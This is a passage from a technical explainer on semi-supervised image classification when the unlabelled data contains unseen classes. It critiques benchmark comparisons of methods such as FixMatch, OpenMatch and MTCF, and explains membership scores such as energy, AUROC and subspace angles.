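| UASD | 61.8% | 61.8% | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

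Unseen-class images lowered the accuracy of 13 of the 15 methods and barely changed the other two, but only six methods finished below the baseline. One of those six, SoftMatch, had an accuracy of 60.7% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so it may not actually be below the baseline. The study's tables of standard deviations omit FixMatch, but its accuracy fell far too much to be ordinary variation.

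Methods designed for unseen classes did not always perform well. OpenMatch, which has a detector for them, lost 24 points, while FlexMatch, which has no detector, stayed above the baseline. Switching to the wrong method can therefore do more harm than the unseen classes themselves.

The results on CIFAR-100 were worse. With 50 seen classes, 50 unseen classes and 1,000 labels, again 20 per class, the baseline reached 42.2%, and all 14 methods tested were below it at $r=1.0$. FixMatch fell from 44.1% to 17.6% and OpenMatch from 36.7% to 29.2%. Some methods fell only slightly short of the baseline. Pi-Model, a simple consistency method, reached 42.0%, and the study reports no spread between runs for this dataset.

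On CIFAR-100, six of the 14 methods scored below the baseline even with a clean pool, meaning unlabelled data with no unseen classes. MTCF, the best of the six methods in the table above, reached only 24.8%, and the largest gain any method made with a clean pool was 3.3 points. Because the semi-supervised methods barely helped on this task even without unseen classes, CIFAR-100 is a poor benchmark for measuring the harm those classes cause.

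### Why a flat curve can mislead

He and colleagues summarise each method's accuracy curve with five numbers. If $A(r_i)$ is the accuracy at the $i$-th tested value of $r$ and $\bar{A}$ is the average over all tested values, these are:

- $R_{\text{slope}}$, the slope of the straight line that best fits the points, where a negative value means that accuracy falls as the unseen-class images increase;
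- global magnitude, $GM = \sum_i |A(r_i)-\bar{A}|$, the total distance of the points from their average;
- the worst adjacent discrepancy, $WAD = \min_i \dfrac{A(r_{i+1})-A(r_i)}{r_{i+1}-r_i}$, the steepest fall between neighbouring points;
- the best adjacent discrepancy, $BAD$, the same expression with a maximum in place of the minimum;
- $P_{AD\ge 0}$, the share of steps at which accuracy does not fall.

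(The paper writes $GM$ as an integral, but adds up the points to calculate it.)

UASD does very well on these measures, with a slope of 0.000 and a $GM$ of 0.005, and He and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the methods designed for unseen classes. Yet its accuracy stayed between 61.6% and 61.9% throughout, against 61.7% for the labels alone. It had gained nothing from the unlabelled examples of seen classes, so there was no gain for the unseen classes to reduce. MTCF scores much worse, with a slope of −0.070 and a $GM$ of 0.119, but it was at least seven points more accurate than UASD at every tested value of $r$.

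All five measures share this weakness because none compares a method with the labelled-only baseline. Any method that ignores the unlabelled pool, including the baseline itself, gets a perfect score on the three global measures, with a slope and $GM$ of zero and a $P_{AD\ge 0}$ of one. The measures describe how sensitive a method is to unseen classes, which is worth knowing only after checking that the method benefits from the pool.

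The adjacent discrepancies also magnify chance differences, because they divide by the small gaps between values of $r$. On CIFAR-10, the method Fix-A-Step has the highest $BAD$, 0.150, because it rose from 55.5% to 58.5% between $r=0.6$ and $r=0.8$, where the standard deviations were 3.0 and 1.3 points. But Fix-A-Step lost 15.3 points over the whole curve, so its $BAD$ would mislead a developer looking for a method that benefits from unseen classes.

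The paper's discussion also takes some values from the wrong columns. For CIFAR-10, it reports $BAD$ values of 0.166 for FlexMatch and 0.111 for VAT, a method based on small worst-case changes to an image. Those are their $GM$ values, and the correct $BAD$ values are 0.020 and 0.000. For CIFAR-100, it reports FlexMatch's $GM$ of 0.208 as its $BAD$, which is 0.050 in the table. The conclusion that FlexMatch is comparatively stable rests partly on these errors. The accuracies also contradict it, since FlexMatch lost about 13 points on each dataset.

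A comparison between experiments has a similar problem. Averaged over the methods, $GM$ was 0.170 when the number of unseen-class images varied and 0.097 when the number of unseen classes varied. He and colleagues infer that methods are more sensitive to the number of images. But the first figure is a sum over seven points, including the clean pool, and the second is a sum over five points without it. Per point, the averages are 0.024 and 0.019. The first experiment also went up to 25,000 unseen-class images while the second stayed at 5,000, so the ranking may reflect only the ranges they chose.

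### Whether unseen classes always do harm

The paper's main claim is that unseen classes do not necessarily harm a classifier and can sometimes improve it. The claim about harm is right if harm means falling below the labelled-only baseline, since nine of the 15 methods avoided that on CIFAR-10. But unseen classes usually reduced accuracy compared with using unlabelled data that contained none. The evidence that they can improve a classifier is mixed.

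One experiment added only 5,000 unseen-class images, all from a single class. FixMatch's accuracy was 61.2% with the clean pool. It rose to 71.0% when the added images were trucks and fell to 50.4% when they were frogs. The method, the number of images and the labels were the same, so the choice of unseen class made a difference of 20.6 points. The gain with trucks does support the claim that unseen-class data can help, but FixMatch had scored below the labelled-only baseline on the clean pool, so it had plenty of room to improve for reasons that have little to do with trucks.

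The number of unseen classes also mattered when He and colleagues spread a fixed total of 5,000 images over one to five of them. VAT's accuracy rose from 60.6% with one class to 67.7% with five, and FreeMatch's from 66.8% to 72.3%. FixMatch's fell from 71.0% to 54.7%, with a low of 44.1% at four classes. A single class might do more damage to most methods because its images tend to attract the same wrong pseudo-label, but the experiment did not test this. On CIFAR-100, spreading the images over 10 to 50 classes made little difference to most methods, and FixMatch's accuracy varied without a trend. Making some unseen classes more common than others had the smallest effect of all on CIFAR-10.

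He and colleagues then replaced the CIFAR-10 classes with handwritten digits from MNIST, which look nothing like photographs of animals or vehicles. The table shows averages over five choices of unseen class, each with 5,000 images.

| Method | Clean pool | One CIFAR-10 class added | One MNIST digit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCF | 77.2% | 69.9% | 60.3% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| VAT | 71.0% | 63.4% | 57.1% |
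| UASD | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 58.2% | 69.7% |

The digits did more damage than the photographs to ten of the 14 methods, although a classifier might be expected to ignore images so unlike those in its task. MTCF and VAT even fell below the baseline. FixMatch, Fix-A-Step and a consistency method called UDA did better with digits than with photographs, and UASD was unaffected by either. Distorted batch statistics could explain the damage from digits, because handwritten numerals have very different pixel values from photographs, but nobody has tested that here.

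The paper's appendix concludes the opposite, that more distant classes have less effect. Its evidence is an experiment in which the added images came from one to five digit classes, and accuracy changed less with the number of classes than it had with CIFAR-10 images. VAT's accuracy stayed between 57.8% and 58.8%, but this was at least 12 points below its accuracy with a clean pool. The steady accuracy shows only that five digit classes are about as harmful as one.

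The experiment that varied the seen-class images provides better evidence of a benefit. When the unlabelled pool contained no seen-class images, nine of the 15 methods still matched or beat the labelled-only baseline. MTCF reached 68.9% and MixMatch 67.8%, gains of 7.2 and 6.1 points. Unseen-class images may have taught the network useful features, as Han and colleagues suggested. But MixMatch also blends labelled images together during training, which can improve a classifier by itself. A labelled-only baseline with the same blending would separate the two effects.

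The clearest upward curves came from ORCA and SORL, two open-world methods that sort unseen-class images into new categories. As $r$ increased from 0.2 to 1.0, ORCA's accuracy on the seen classes rose from 51.2% to 68.2% and SORL's from 50.2% to 72.9%. Both started well below the 61.7% baseline and finished above it. He and colleagues did not run either method with a clean pool, so these curves can't show whether a pool with unseen classes is better than one without.

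Their results on other kinds of data are weaker evidence of harm, because they include no labelled-only baseline. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, FixMatch's accuracy fell only from 28.2% to 25.4%. The paper also describes tables of numerical measurements as less vulnerable than images. That fits its forest-cover data, where accuracies moved by a point or two, but on a letter-recognition dataset MTCF fell from 70.6% to 51.2%. The results on news articles were too erratic to interpret. FlexMatch rose from 73.4% on the clean pool to 95.7% at $r=0.4$, then fell to 80.3% at $r=0.5$.

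### A 2026 comparison with the opposite ranking

*Geometric Gradient Rectification*, by Chen, Shao and colleagues, reports results that favour FixMatch, whereas the 2025 study alone would probably lead a developer to avoid it. With six seen and four unseen classes from CIFAR-10 and five labels per class, FixMatch reached 83.65%, compared with 26.72% for the labelled-only baseline and 47.26% for OpenMatch. The next table compares the two studies.

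| Source and task | Labels per class | Labels alone | FixMatch | OpenMatch | MTCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-10, clean pool | 20 | 61.7% | 61.2% | 71.3% | 77.2% |
| Same, $r=1.0$ | 20 | 61.7% | 36.5% | 47.3% | 69.2% |
| Chen, Shao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, mixed pool | 5 | 26.7% | 83.7% | 47.3% | 40.7% |
| Same | 25 | 38.3% | 93.5% | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-100, clean pool | 20 | 42.2% | 44.1% | 36.7% | 24.8% |
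| Same, $r=1.0$ | 20 | 42.2% | 17.6% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| Chen, Shao and colleagues, CIFAR-100, mixed pool | 25 | 44.1% | 69.0% | 65.7% | 55.0% |

Chen, Shao and colleagues tested 11 existing methods in nine CIFAR settings, and all of them beat the labelled-only baseline in every setting. All 11 also beat it on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 classes of larger photographs. With 1% of the ImageNet-30 labels, FixMatch reached 73.92% accuracy and the baseline reached 31.87%. FixMatch also beat OpenMatch in all 11 settings.

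The number of labels cannot explain the conflict, because FixMatch did much better in the 2026 study with five labels per class than in the 2025 study with 20. The unseen classes cannot explain it either, since FixMatch was already weak in the 2025 study when the pool had none. A shortage of seen-class images is also an unlikely explanation, because FixMatch still reached only 60.3% when He and colleagues used all the seen-class images and kept the unseen ones fixed.

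On CIFAR-10, the choice of classes probably explains some of the difference between the baselines. The CIFAR-100 rows make a better comparison because both studies use 50 seen and 50 unseen classes, their label counts are similar, and their labelled-only baselines are within two points of each other. Yet their FixMatch results differ by 25 points, even between the 2025 clean pool and the 2026 mixed pool.

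The remaining differences are in the network, the code and the training. He and colleagues used ResNet-50, a large network designed for bigger images than CIFAR's, and a toolkit called LAMDA-SSL. Chen, Shao and colleagues used WideResNet-28-2, the much smaller network from the 2018 study, and a different codebase called USB. They also tuned each method on validation data, starting from the settings in its original paper. He and colleagues don't report how long they trained, and FixMatch usually needs a long run before it outperforms a labelled-only baseline. Any of these differences could be responsible, and the two papers don't give enough information to separate their effects.

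In the original FixMatch paper, Sohn and colleagues obtained an error of 5.07% on clean CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class. He and colleagues found an error of 38.8% with 20 labels per class, so their FixMatch implementation was performing poorly even before unseen classes were added. Their curve therefore probably exaggerates the damage that unseen classes do to a well-trained FixMatch. Some damage is still likely, since *C-Score* found a loss of nine points in a separate set of runs.

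The 2026 comparison is also biased towards favourable results. Chen, Shao and colleagues left out earlier methods that often do worse than labels alone when the pool contains unseen classes, so the consistent gains they found are weak evidence about semi-supervised methods in general. They did no runs with a clean pool, so FixMatch's 83.65% could be far below what it would have reached without the unseen classes. They also reported the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from each run that had the best closed-set accuracy on validation data. If a run peaked early and then deteriorated as wrong pseudo-labels accumulated, they reported the peak. A developer with 30 labelled images could not choose checkpoints so well.

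Neither ranking can safely be applied to a new dataset. OpenMatch was ten points better than FixMatch on one version of CIFAR-10 and 36 points worse on another. A developer needs to test the methods with the data, network and code that the final classifier will use.

### A three-arm test

Such a test trains the same classifier in three ways: on the labels alone, on the labels plus a cleaned pool, and on the labels plus the full pool. The cleaned pool is the full pool with the unseen-class examples taken out and nothing put in their place. The results are related by

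$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{labels}} = \left(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{labels}}\right) + \left(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{clean}}\right),$$

where each $A$ is a closed-set accuracy. The left side shows whether the pool is worth using as it is. The first term on the right shows what the method gains from seen-class examples, and the second what the unseen classes add or take away.

Instead of sorting the full crawl of 100,000 photographs by hand, the developer of the animal classifier could draw 3,000 at random and mark each one as "one of the six" or "something else". If 1,800 show one of the six animals, those form the cleaned pool and all 3,000 form the full pool. The count also gives an estimate of the mismatch ratio, here 40%. A small pool may understate both the gain and the damage, so the developer should finally train on all 100,000 and compare the result with training on the labelled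 data alone.

While checking the photographs, the developer could often name the animal with little extra effort. It is then worth training a classifier on those 1,800 new labels as well. If it beats the other three, the effort is better spent on labelling. This is less likely to work when a quick look is enough to exclude an image but only a specialist can name its class, as with many medical scans.

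The comparison is fair only if the three arms differ only in their data. They need the same network, the same starting weights if it is pretrained, and the same image alterations. Each arm, including the labelled-only one, should get the same number of tuning trials. The developer should tune the full-pool arm separately from the cleaned-pool arm, which the 2018 test did not do, because a threshold that suits a clean pool may be too low for a mixed one. The rule for choosing a checkpoint must also be the same for all arms, be settled in advance, and use only validation labels that the developer has. When there are few of these labels, sampling error can easily exceed the difference between two settings, which is a reason to try a handful of settings rather than hundreds.

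It is essential to repeat the comparison with several random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's initial weights, and in the 2025 study it also determined which images had labels. With five labels per class, FixMatch's accuracy in the 2026 study had a standard deviation of 5.03 points over three seeds. If all three arms use the same seeds and labelled images, the developer can subtract the results seed by seed, which removes some of that variation. Suppose the full pool changes accuracy by +3, +1, −4, +2 and +3 points over five seeds. The average is +1, but its standard error is about 1.3 points, so the test has not shown an improvement, and one of the five runs was clearly worse.

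What to do next depends on the pattern.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Clean pool about equal to labels alone | The method gains nothing even from seen classes, so a filter will not rescue it. Change the settings or the method first. |
| Clean pool best, full pool still above labels alone | The full pool is usable, and a good filter could recover up to the difference between the two pools. |
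| Clean pool best, full pool below labels alone | Filter the pool, try another method, or leave the pool out. |
| Full pool about equal to clean pool, both above labels alone | The unseen classes cost little accuracy, so a filter has little to recover. |
| Full pool best | The unseen-class examples help, and removing them would lose accuracy. |

In the 2025 results on CIFAR-10, UASD belongs in the first row, FlexMatch in the second and FreeMatch in the third.

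All of this concerns the first harm. To measure the second, a confident wrong answer for something the classifier has never learned, the test set needs photographs of unseen classes, preferably including some kinds that are absent from the pool. Chen, Shao and colleagues use *open-set balanced accuracy*, which treats all unseen classes as one extra class called "unknown". With $K$ seen classes it is

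$$\frac{1}{K+1}\left(a_1 + \dots + a_K + a_{\text{unknown}}\right),$$

where each $a$ is the share of test examples in that class that the classifier gets right.

This average can hide the errors it is meant to expose, because "unknown" counts as only one class among $K+1$. In the 2026 study with five labels per class on CIFAR-10, IOMatch had a closed-set accuracy of 89.87% and an open-set balanced accuracy of 72.50%. A classifier with the same closed-set accuracy that never answered "unknown" would score $6 \times 89.87\% / 7 = 77.0\%$, despite getting every unseen-class image wrong. With 50 seen classes, a classifier that never answers "unknown" loses less than 2% of the possible score. It is better to report closed-set accuracy and the share of unseen-class test images confidently assigned to a seen class separately for each arm, since a pool could raise closed-set accuracy by five points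 while doubling that share.

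## Scoring unlabelled examples for membership of a seen class

The developer of the animal classifier can sort 3,000 photographs by hand, but the other 97,000 need an automatic method. Most methods give each unlabelled example a *membership score*, which estimates how likely it is to belong to a seen class. Training can then leave out the low-scoring examples, give them less weight or use them differently. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) distinguishes scores based on a network's outputs from those based on its features. Other methods train an extra detector.

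### AUROC

Most papers measure a score by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of seen-class examples accepted against the share of unseen-class examples accepted, as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The area has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that a random seen-class example scores higher than a random unseen-class one, with ties counting as half:

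$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{seen}}) > s(x_{\text{unseen}})\big).$$

Suppose three photographs from seen classes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two photographs of foxes, an unseen class, score 0.85 and 0.3. The seen-class photograph outscores the fox in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank unseen classes above seen ones.

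AUROC does not depend on the mismatch ratio, so even when it is high, many of the accepted photographs can belong to unseen classes. For example, a threshold might accept 90% of seen-class photographs and 10% of unseen-class ones, which is typical of an AUROC of about 0.965. Unseen classes would then make up 7% of the accepted photographs at a mismatch ratio of 40%, and half at a ratio of 90%. The developer can check both figures on the 3,000 photographs already sorted.

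### Highest softmax probability and entropy

The simplest membership score is the highest class probability, $\max_k p_k$. Another is the negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which uses all the probabilities. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same highest probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Neither score needs extra training.

Both fail on an unseen-class image that gets a confident prediction, like the fox with 0.954 for "dog" in the earlier example. With few labels, such errors can be common enough to make the score useless. Yu, Ikami and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested the highest probability on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class. Its AUROC was 0.51 against images from Tiny ImageNet, 0.54 against scenes from LSUN and 0.32 against random Gaussian noise. With the house numbers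 of SVHN as the seen classes, and again 25 labels per class, the AUROC was 0.03 against uniform noise, which means the classifier was almost always more confident about noise than about digits.

Yu and colleagues also tried ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters the input before reading the probability. ODIN raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only to 0.55 against Tiny ImageNet and 0.58 against LSUN. It normally starts from a classifier trained on plenty of labelled data.

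### What energy adds

Probabilities discard some of the information in the logits. Consider two images in the three-class version of the animal classifier.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (dog, cat, horse) | (6, 2, 1) | (3, −1, −2) |
| Highest probability | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Entropy | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Energy | −6.02 | −3.02 |

Each logit of image B is three lower than that of image A. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are identical and both images clear FixMatch's threshold of 0.95. The *energy* keeps the overall level:

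$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

For image A, the sum is $e^6 + e^2 + e^1 \approx 413.5$, so the energy $E(x)$ is minus its logarithm, −6.02. Lower energy is evidence of a seen class, so the membership score is $-E(x)$. Computing the energy requires no extra training either. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real pair of images with softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99. The first image came from the training distribution and had an energy of −11.19. The second came from SVHN and had an energy of −7.11.

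The relation between the two scores is

$$E(x) = \log\big(\max_k p_k\big) - \max_k z_k.$$

When the classifier is confident, the first term is close to zero and the energy is roughly minus the largest logit. The energy therefore mostly adds information about the size of that logit.

A large logit shows that the image has features the network associates with a class, but an image from an unseen class can have those features too. A fox has ears and fur like a dog's, so image A could be a fox and image B an unusual dog.

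Some papers justify using energy by relating it to probability density. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that energies can define a density over images, $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the total equal one. The survey adds that cross-entropy training tends to lower the energy of the training data. But cross-entropy training does not fit this density to the data. Adding any number $c(x)$ to all the logits of an image lowers its energy by $c(x)$ without changing its class probabilities or its loss. Two networks could therefore classify every image identically but rank the images differently by energy.

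Pseudo-labelling can also lower the energy of unseen-class images, which makes them look more like members of a seen class. In the earlier FixMatch example, the strongly augmented version of the fox had logits of (2, 1, 0.5) and an energy of −2.46. One full gradient step towards "dog" changes the logits to about (2.37, 0.77, 0.36) and lowers the energy to −2.66.

Energy also has no fixed scale, so a threshold such as 0.5 has no meaning. Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision*, set thresholds at the median energy of the labelled images plus or minus a multiple of the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. A network that has memorised its few labelled images may give them unusually low energies, which would make the threshold too strict for new images of the same classes. In a test on classifying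 text messages by intent, *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) found that energy separated seen from unseen intents better than softmax, but some messages with unseen intents still passed the threshold.

### OpenMatch: a detector for each class

*OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) adds a detector to the ordinary classifier, made up of one small yes-or-no classifier for each seen class. These all use the same features as the main classifier. The dog classifier returns $o_{\text{dog}}(x)$, its probability that the image $x$ shows a dog. Unlike softmax probabilities, the probabilities for the six classes do not have to add up to one, so all six can be low for a fox.

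Training combines five losses.

1. The main classifier learns from the labelled images with the usual cross-entropy.
2. The detectors learn from the same images. For an image $x$ of class $y$, their loss is
$$\ell_{\text{ova}} = -\log o_y(x) - \min_{j\neq y}\log\big(1-o_j(x)\big).$$
The second term uses only the wrong class with the highest probability. If a dog photograph gets 0.9 from the dog detector, 0.3 from the cat detector and 0.05 from the horse detector, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.7$, or 0.46. The horse detector gets no update because the cat detector made the larger error.
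3. An entropy loss on the unlabelled images pushes each detector's answer towards a definite yes or no.
4. The *open-set consistency loss* compares the detectors' answers for two random crops of each unlabelled image, $T_1(u_b)$ and $T_2(u_b)$:
$$\ell_{\text{oc}} = \frac{2}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big(o_j\big(T_1(u_b)\big)-o_j\big(T_2(u_b)\big)\Big)^2.$$
The factor of two appears because the paper counts the difference in both the "yes" and the "no" probability.
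5. After ten epochs, the FixMatch loss begins on the unlabelled images that the detector accepts. An *epoch* here is a block of 1,024 updates. The main classifier first chooses its most probable class $\hat{y}$, and the detector accepts the image if $o_{\hat{y}}(x) \ge 0.5$. OpenMatch repeats this selection every epoch.

The consistency loss is useful because it needs no pseudo-label. If the dog detector gives 0.7 for one crop of a fox and 0.5 for another, the difference adds $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$ to the sum for this image. The update moves the two scores closer together without requiring a "yes" or "no". Saito and colleagues give this loss a weight of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.1 for the entropy loss, which pushes towards a decision.

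Their ablation, which removes one component at a time, supports this choice. Without the FixMatch loss, adding open-set consistency raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.758 to 0.968 with 400 labels per class, and from about 0.605 to 0.813 with 50. Applying the same kind of loss to the main classifier instead gave 0.885 and 0.706. The benefit therefore comes partly from consistency training in general and partly from applying it to the detector.

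The next table gives AUROC for the full method. The "labels alone" network has the same type of detector but no unlabelled images.

| Seen and unseen classes | Labels per class | Labels alone | MTCF | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 animals and 4 vehicles | 50 | 0.639 | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| Same | 400 | 0.768 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 and 45 | 50 | 0.766 | 0.812 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 and 20 | 50 | 0.703 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
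| Same | 100 | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.868 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 and 10 | 130 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.964 |

Some features of the set-up made detection easier. The vehicles in CIFAR-10 look very different from its animals. On CIFAR-100, Saito and colleagues split the classes so that no unseen class came from the same family as a seen one. They also tuned the method with 50 extra labelled images per seen class on both datasets. In the first row, that doubles the number of labels the developer needs.

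OpenMatch could also detect some classes that were absent from the unlabelled pool, which is relevant to the second harm because users may submit things that no crawl contained. After training on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels per class, its average AUROC on four other image collections was 0.950, compared with 0.916 for a network trained with labels for every seen-class image. But when trained on ImageNet-30, OpenMatch had a lower AUROC against flower photographs than its fully labelled counterpart (0.808 versus 0.882).

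OpenMatch's main weakness is how its detectors learn what to reject. The dog detector's labelled examples of "not a dog" are all cats, horses and other seen animals. A boundary that separates dogs from horses may leave foxes on the dog side, and the consistency loss would then make that wrong answer more stable. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that unseen classes similar to seen ones are difficult to detect. OpenMatch also lost accuracy in the later comparisons described above, despite its high AUROCs.

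### MTCF: learning the scores during training

MTCF, the method of Yu and colleagues, trains an extra output to distinguish labelled images from images of unseen classes. This output is an outlier score $s$ between 0 and 1, so the membership score is $1-s$. The target for $s$ is 0 for every labelled image and starts at 1 for every unlabelled image. Many of the unlabelled images start with the wrong target because the pool also contains seen animals, so MTCF treats these targets as noisy labels and tries to correct them.

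Each epoch has two steps.

1. The network's parameters change while the targets stay fixed. With $\hat{s}(x)$ for the network's prediction, $n_l$ labelled images and $n_u$ unlabelled ones, the detection loss is
$$L_{\text{ood}} = -\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{x\in D_l}\log\big(1-\hat{s}(x)\big) - \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}\Big[s_i\log \hat{s}(x_i)+(1-s_i)\log\big(1-\hat{s}(x_i)\big)\Big].$$
2. The parameters stay fixed, and the network's prediction for each unlabelled image becomes its new target, $s_i \leftarrow \hat{s}(x_i)$.

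An unlabelled image of a dog, for example, starts with a target of 1. It resembles the labelled dogs, whose target is 0, so the network might predict 0.6 for it, and this prediction becomes its target for the next epoch. If training on the labelled dogs then lowers the prediction to 0.3, the target falls again. An unlabelled truck resembles no labelled image, so its target can stay near 1. The approach relies on an earlier finding that networks trained with a high learning rate are less likely to memorise wrong labels.

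MTCF trains only the detector for the first 100 epochs and starts updating the targets at epoch 10. It then trains the detector and the classifier together for 1,024 epochs, passing only the accepted images to MixMatch, the semi-supervised method it uses.

An error in the scores can persist, because once a prediction has become the target, the image's own gradient is zero until other images change the network. So if a fox gets a low outlier score early in training, that score is unlikely to be corrected. The detector might also learn to recognise an image's source. If the labelled photographs came from the developer's phone and the unlabelled pool came from the web, image quality could distinguish the two sets better than the animals do.

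To choose a threshold, MTCF uses Otsu's method, originally a way of separating the foreground of a picture from its background. The method tries every threshold $t$ and picks the one that maximises the variance between the two resulting groups,

$$w_0(t)\,w_1(t)\,\big(m_0(t)-m_1(t)\big)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of the images on either side and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are their average scores.

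Otsu's method fails when one group is very small. Suppose half of the seen-class images have an outlier score of 0, the harder half score 0.4, and all unseen-class images score 1. If 4% of the pool belongs to unseen classes, the correct split gives a between-group variance of 0.025, while a split between 0 and 0.4 gives 0.050. Otsu's method therefore chooses the second split and rejects the harder seen-class images as well as the unseen-class ones. If half of the pool belongs to unseen classes, it chooses the correct split, which gives 0.16 compared with 0.12 for the other.

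Yu and colleagues found this pattern when they trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class and added different numbers of LSUN images.

| LSUN images added | Mismatch ratio | MixMatch accuracy | MTCF accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 88.16% | 84.82% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 82.98% | 86.20% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 76.32% | 86.65% |
| 20,000 | 31% | 70.3% | 85.83% |

With 2,000 unseen-class images, using the detector was worse than ignoring the problem. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the threshold.

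In tests with 10,000 images added, MTCF's scores were excellent, with an AUROC of 0.989 for Tiny ImageNet, 0.998 for LSUN and 1.000 for both kinds of noise. But Tiny ImageNet and LSUN are different collections from CIFAR-10, and the noise was not photographic, so the detector could have succeeded without learning much about classes. If all the images came from a single web crawl, it would have fewer such differences to use.

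### Scores from a teacher network

A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its own errors. *Safe-Student for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning with Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (He, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses a teacher network to score the unlabelled images and trains a separate student network on the result. The teacher's score, *energy discrepancy*, uses energy to separate the images into likely seen and unseen classes. Training pushes the student's predictions for images from likely unseen classes towards an even split over the seen classes.

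The two networks usually remain linked through a moving average of their parameters,

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}},$$

where an $m$ close to 1 makes the teacher change slowly. This reduces the effect of a single bad update, but a teacher that has learned from the same few labels can still mistake foxes for dogs. If the student learns that mistake, the moving average passes it back.

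*SAFER-STUDENT for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with a more general framework called "Discrepancy with Raw". It also adds an energy-based loss to calibrate the student on the unseen-class images that the teacher finds. According to the paper, an unsuitable score function, an uncalibrated model and a small number of labels all limit detection. A teacher can address the first two, but it does not supply more labels.

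*CaliMatch* tests Safe-Student independently, using a reimplementation because no official code was found. It pretrains the teacher for 100,000 steps, then updates it every 50,000 steps with $m = 0.996$. With at most ten updates in a run of 500,000 steps, the teacher would keep about 96% of its weight on the pretrained parameters. The detection results may therefore be weak evidence about a teacher that learns alongside the student.

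### ProSub: the angle to the seen classes

Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2024), in *ProSub*, score an image by its features. They keep a moving average of the labelled features for each class, giving one mean $c_k$ per class. These means span a *subspace*, the set of all their weighted sums. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's features $h$ and that subspace:

$$s(h) = \frac{\lVert QQ^{\top}h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

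where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and $QQ^{\top}h$ is the part of $h$ that lies inside it.

Suppose there are three features, and the means for dog and cat are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The subspace is then the plane in which the third feature is zero. A fox with features (2, 1, 2) has a length of 3, and the part inside the plane, (2, 1, 0), has a length of 2.24, so its score is 0.75. An odd-looking cat with features (1, 1, 0.2) scores 0.99, although it lies exactly between the two classes. A softmax score would probably reject this cat, so scoring by angle can keep some of the hard seen-class examples described earlier.

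A drawback of this property is that an unseen animal whose features are a blend of dog and cat lies near the plane too. The score also depends on having many more features than classes, because every image would score 1 if the class means spanned the whole feature space. Wallin and colleagues used a network with 512 features for 100 classes.

The network also has to be trained in a way that makes the angle informative. ProSub adds a self-supervised loss on all unlabelled images, which trains the network to predict the features of a weakly altered image from those of a strongly altered version of the same image. This loss doesn't depend on the image's class, so it applies to foxes as well as dogs. The next table compares scores on the same networks after a first stage of training with this loss and the labels, before any loss on the scores themselves is added.

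| Score | CIFAR-100 seen, CIFAR-10 unseen, 25 labels per class | ImageNet, 50 seen and 50 unseen, 100 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Energy | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Largest logit | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Distance to nearest class mean | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Cosine with nearest class mean | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Angle to subspace | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Energy improved AUROC by only 0.02 or 0.03 over the highest probability. The angle did much better. But on networks trained with labels for all the seen-class images and no unlabelled pool, the angle's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.58, below energy's on both datasets, so a developer can't simply add it to an existing classifier.

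ProSub turns the angle into a probability by fitting one curve to the scores of seen classes and another to those of unseen classes. Both are Beta distributions, a flexible family for values between 0 and 1. The fit starts from rough guesses. In each batch, the method estimates how likely each image is to belong to either group, then adjusts the two curves with those estimates. Bayes' rule gives

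$$P(\text{seen}\mid s) = \frac{\pi\,p_{\text{seen}}(s)}{\pi\,p_{\text{seen}}(s)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{unseen}}(s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the pool that belongs to seen classes. If a score is four times as likely in the seen group, the probability of membership is 86% at $\pi = 0.6$ but only 31% at $\pi = 0.1$.

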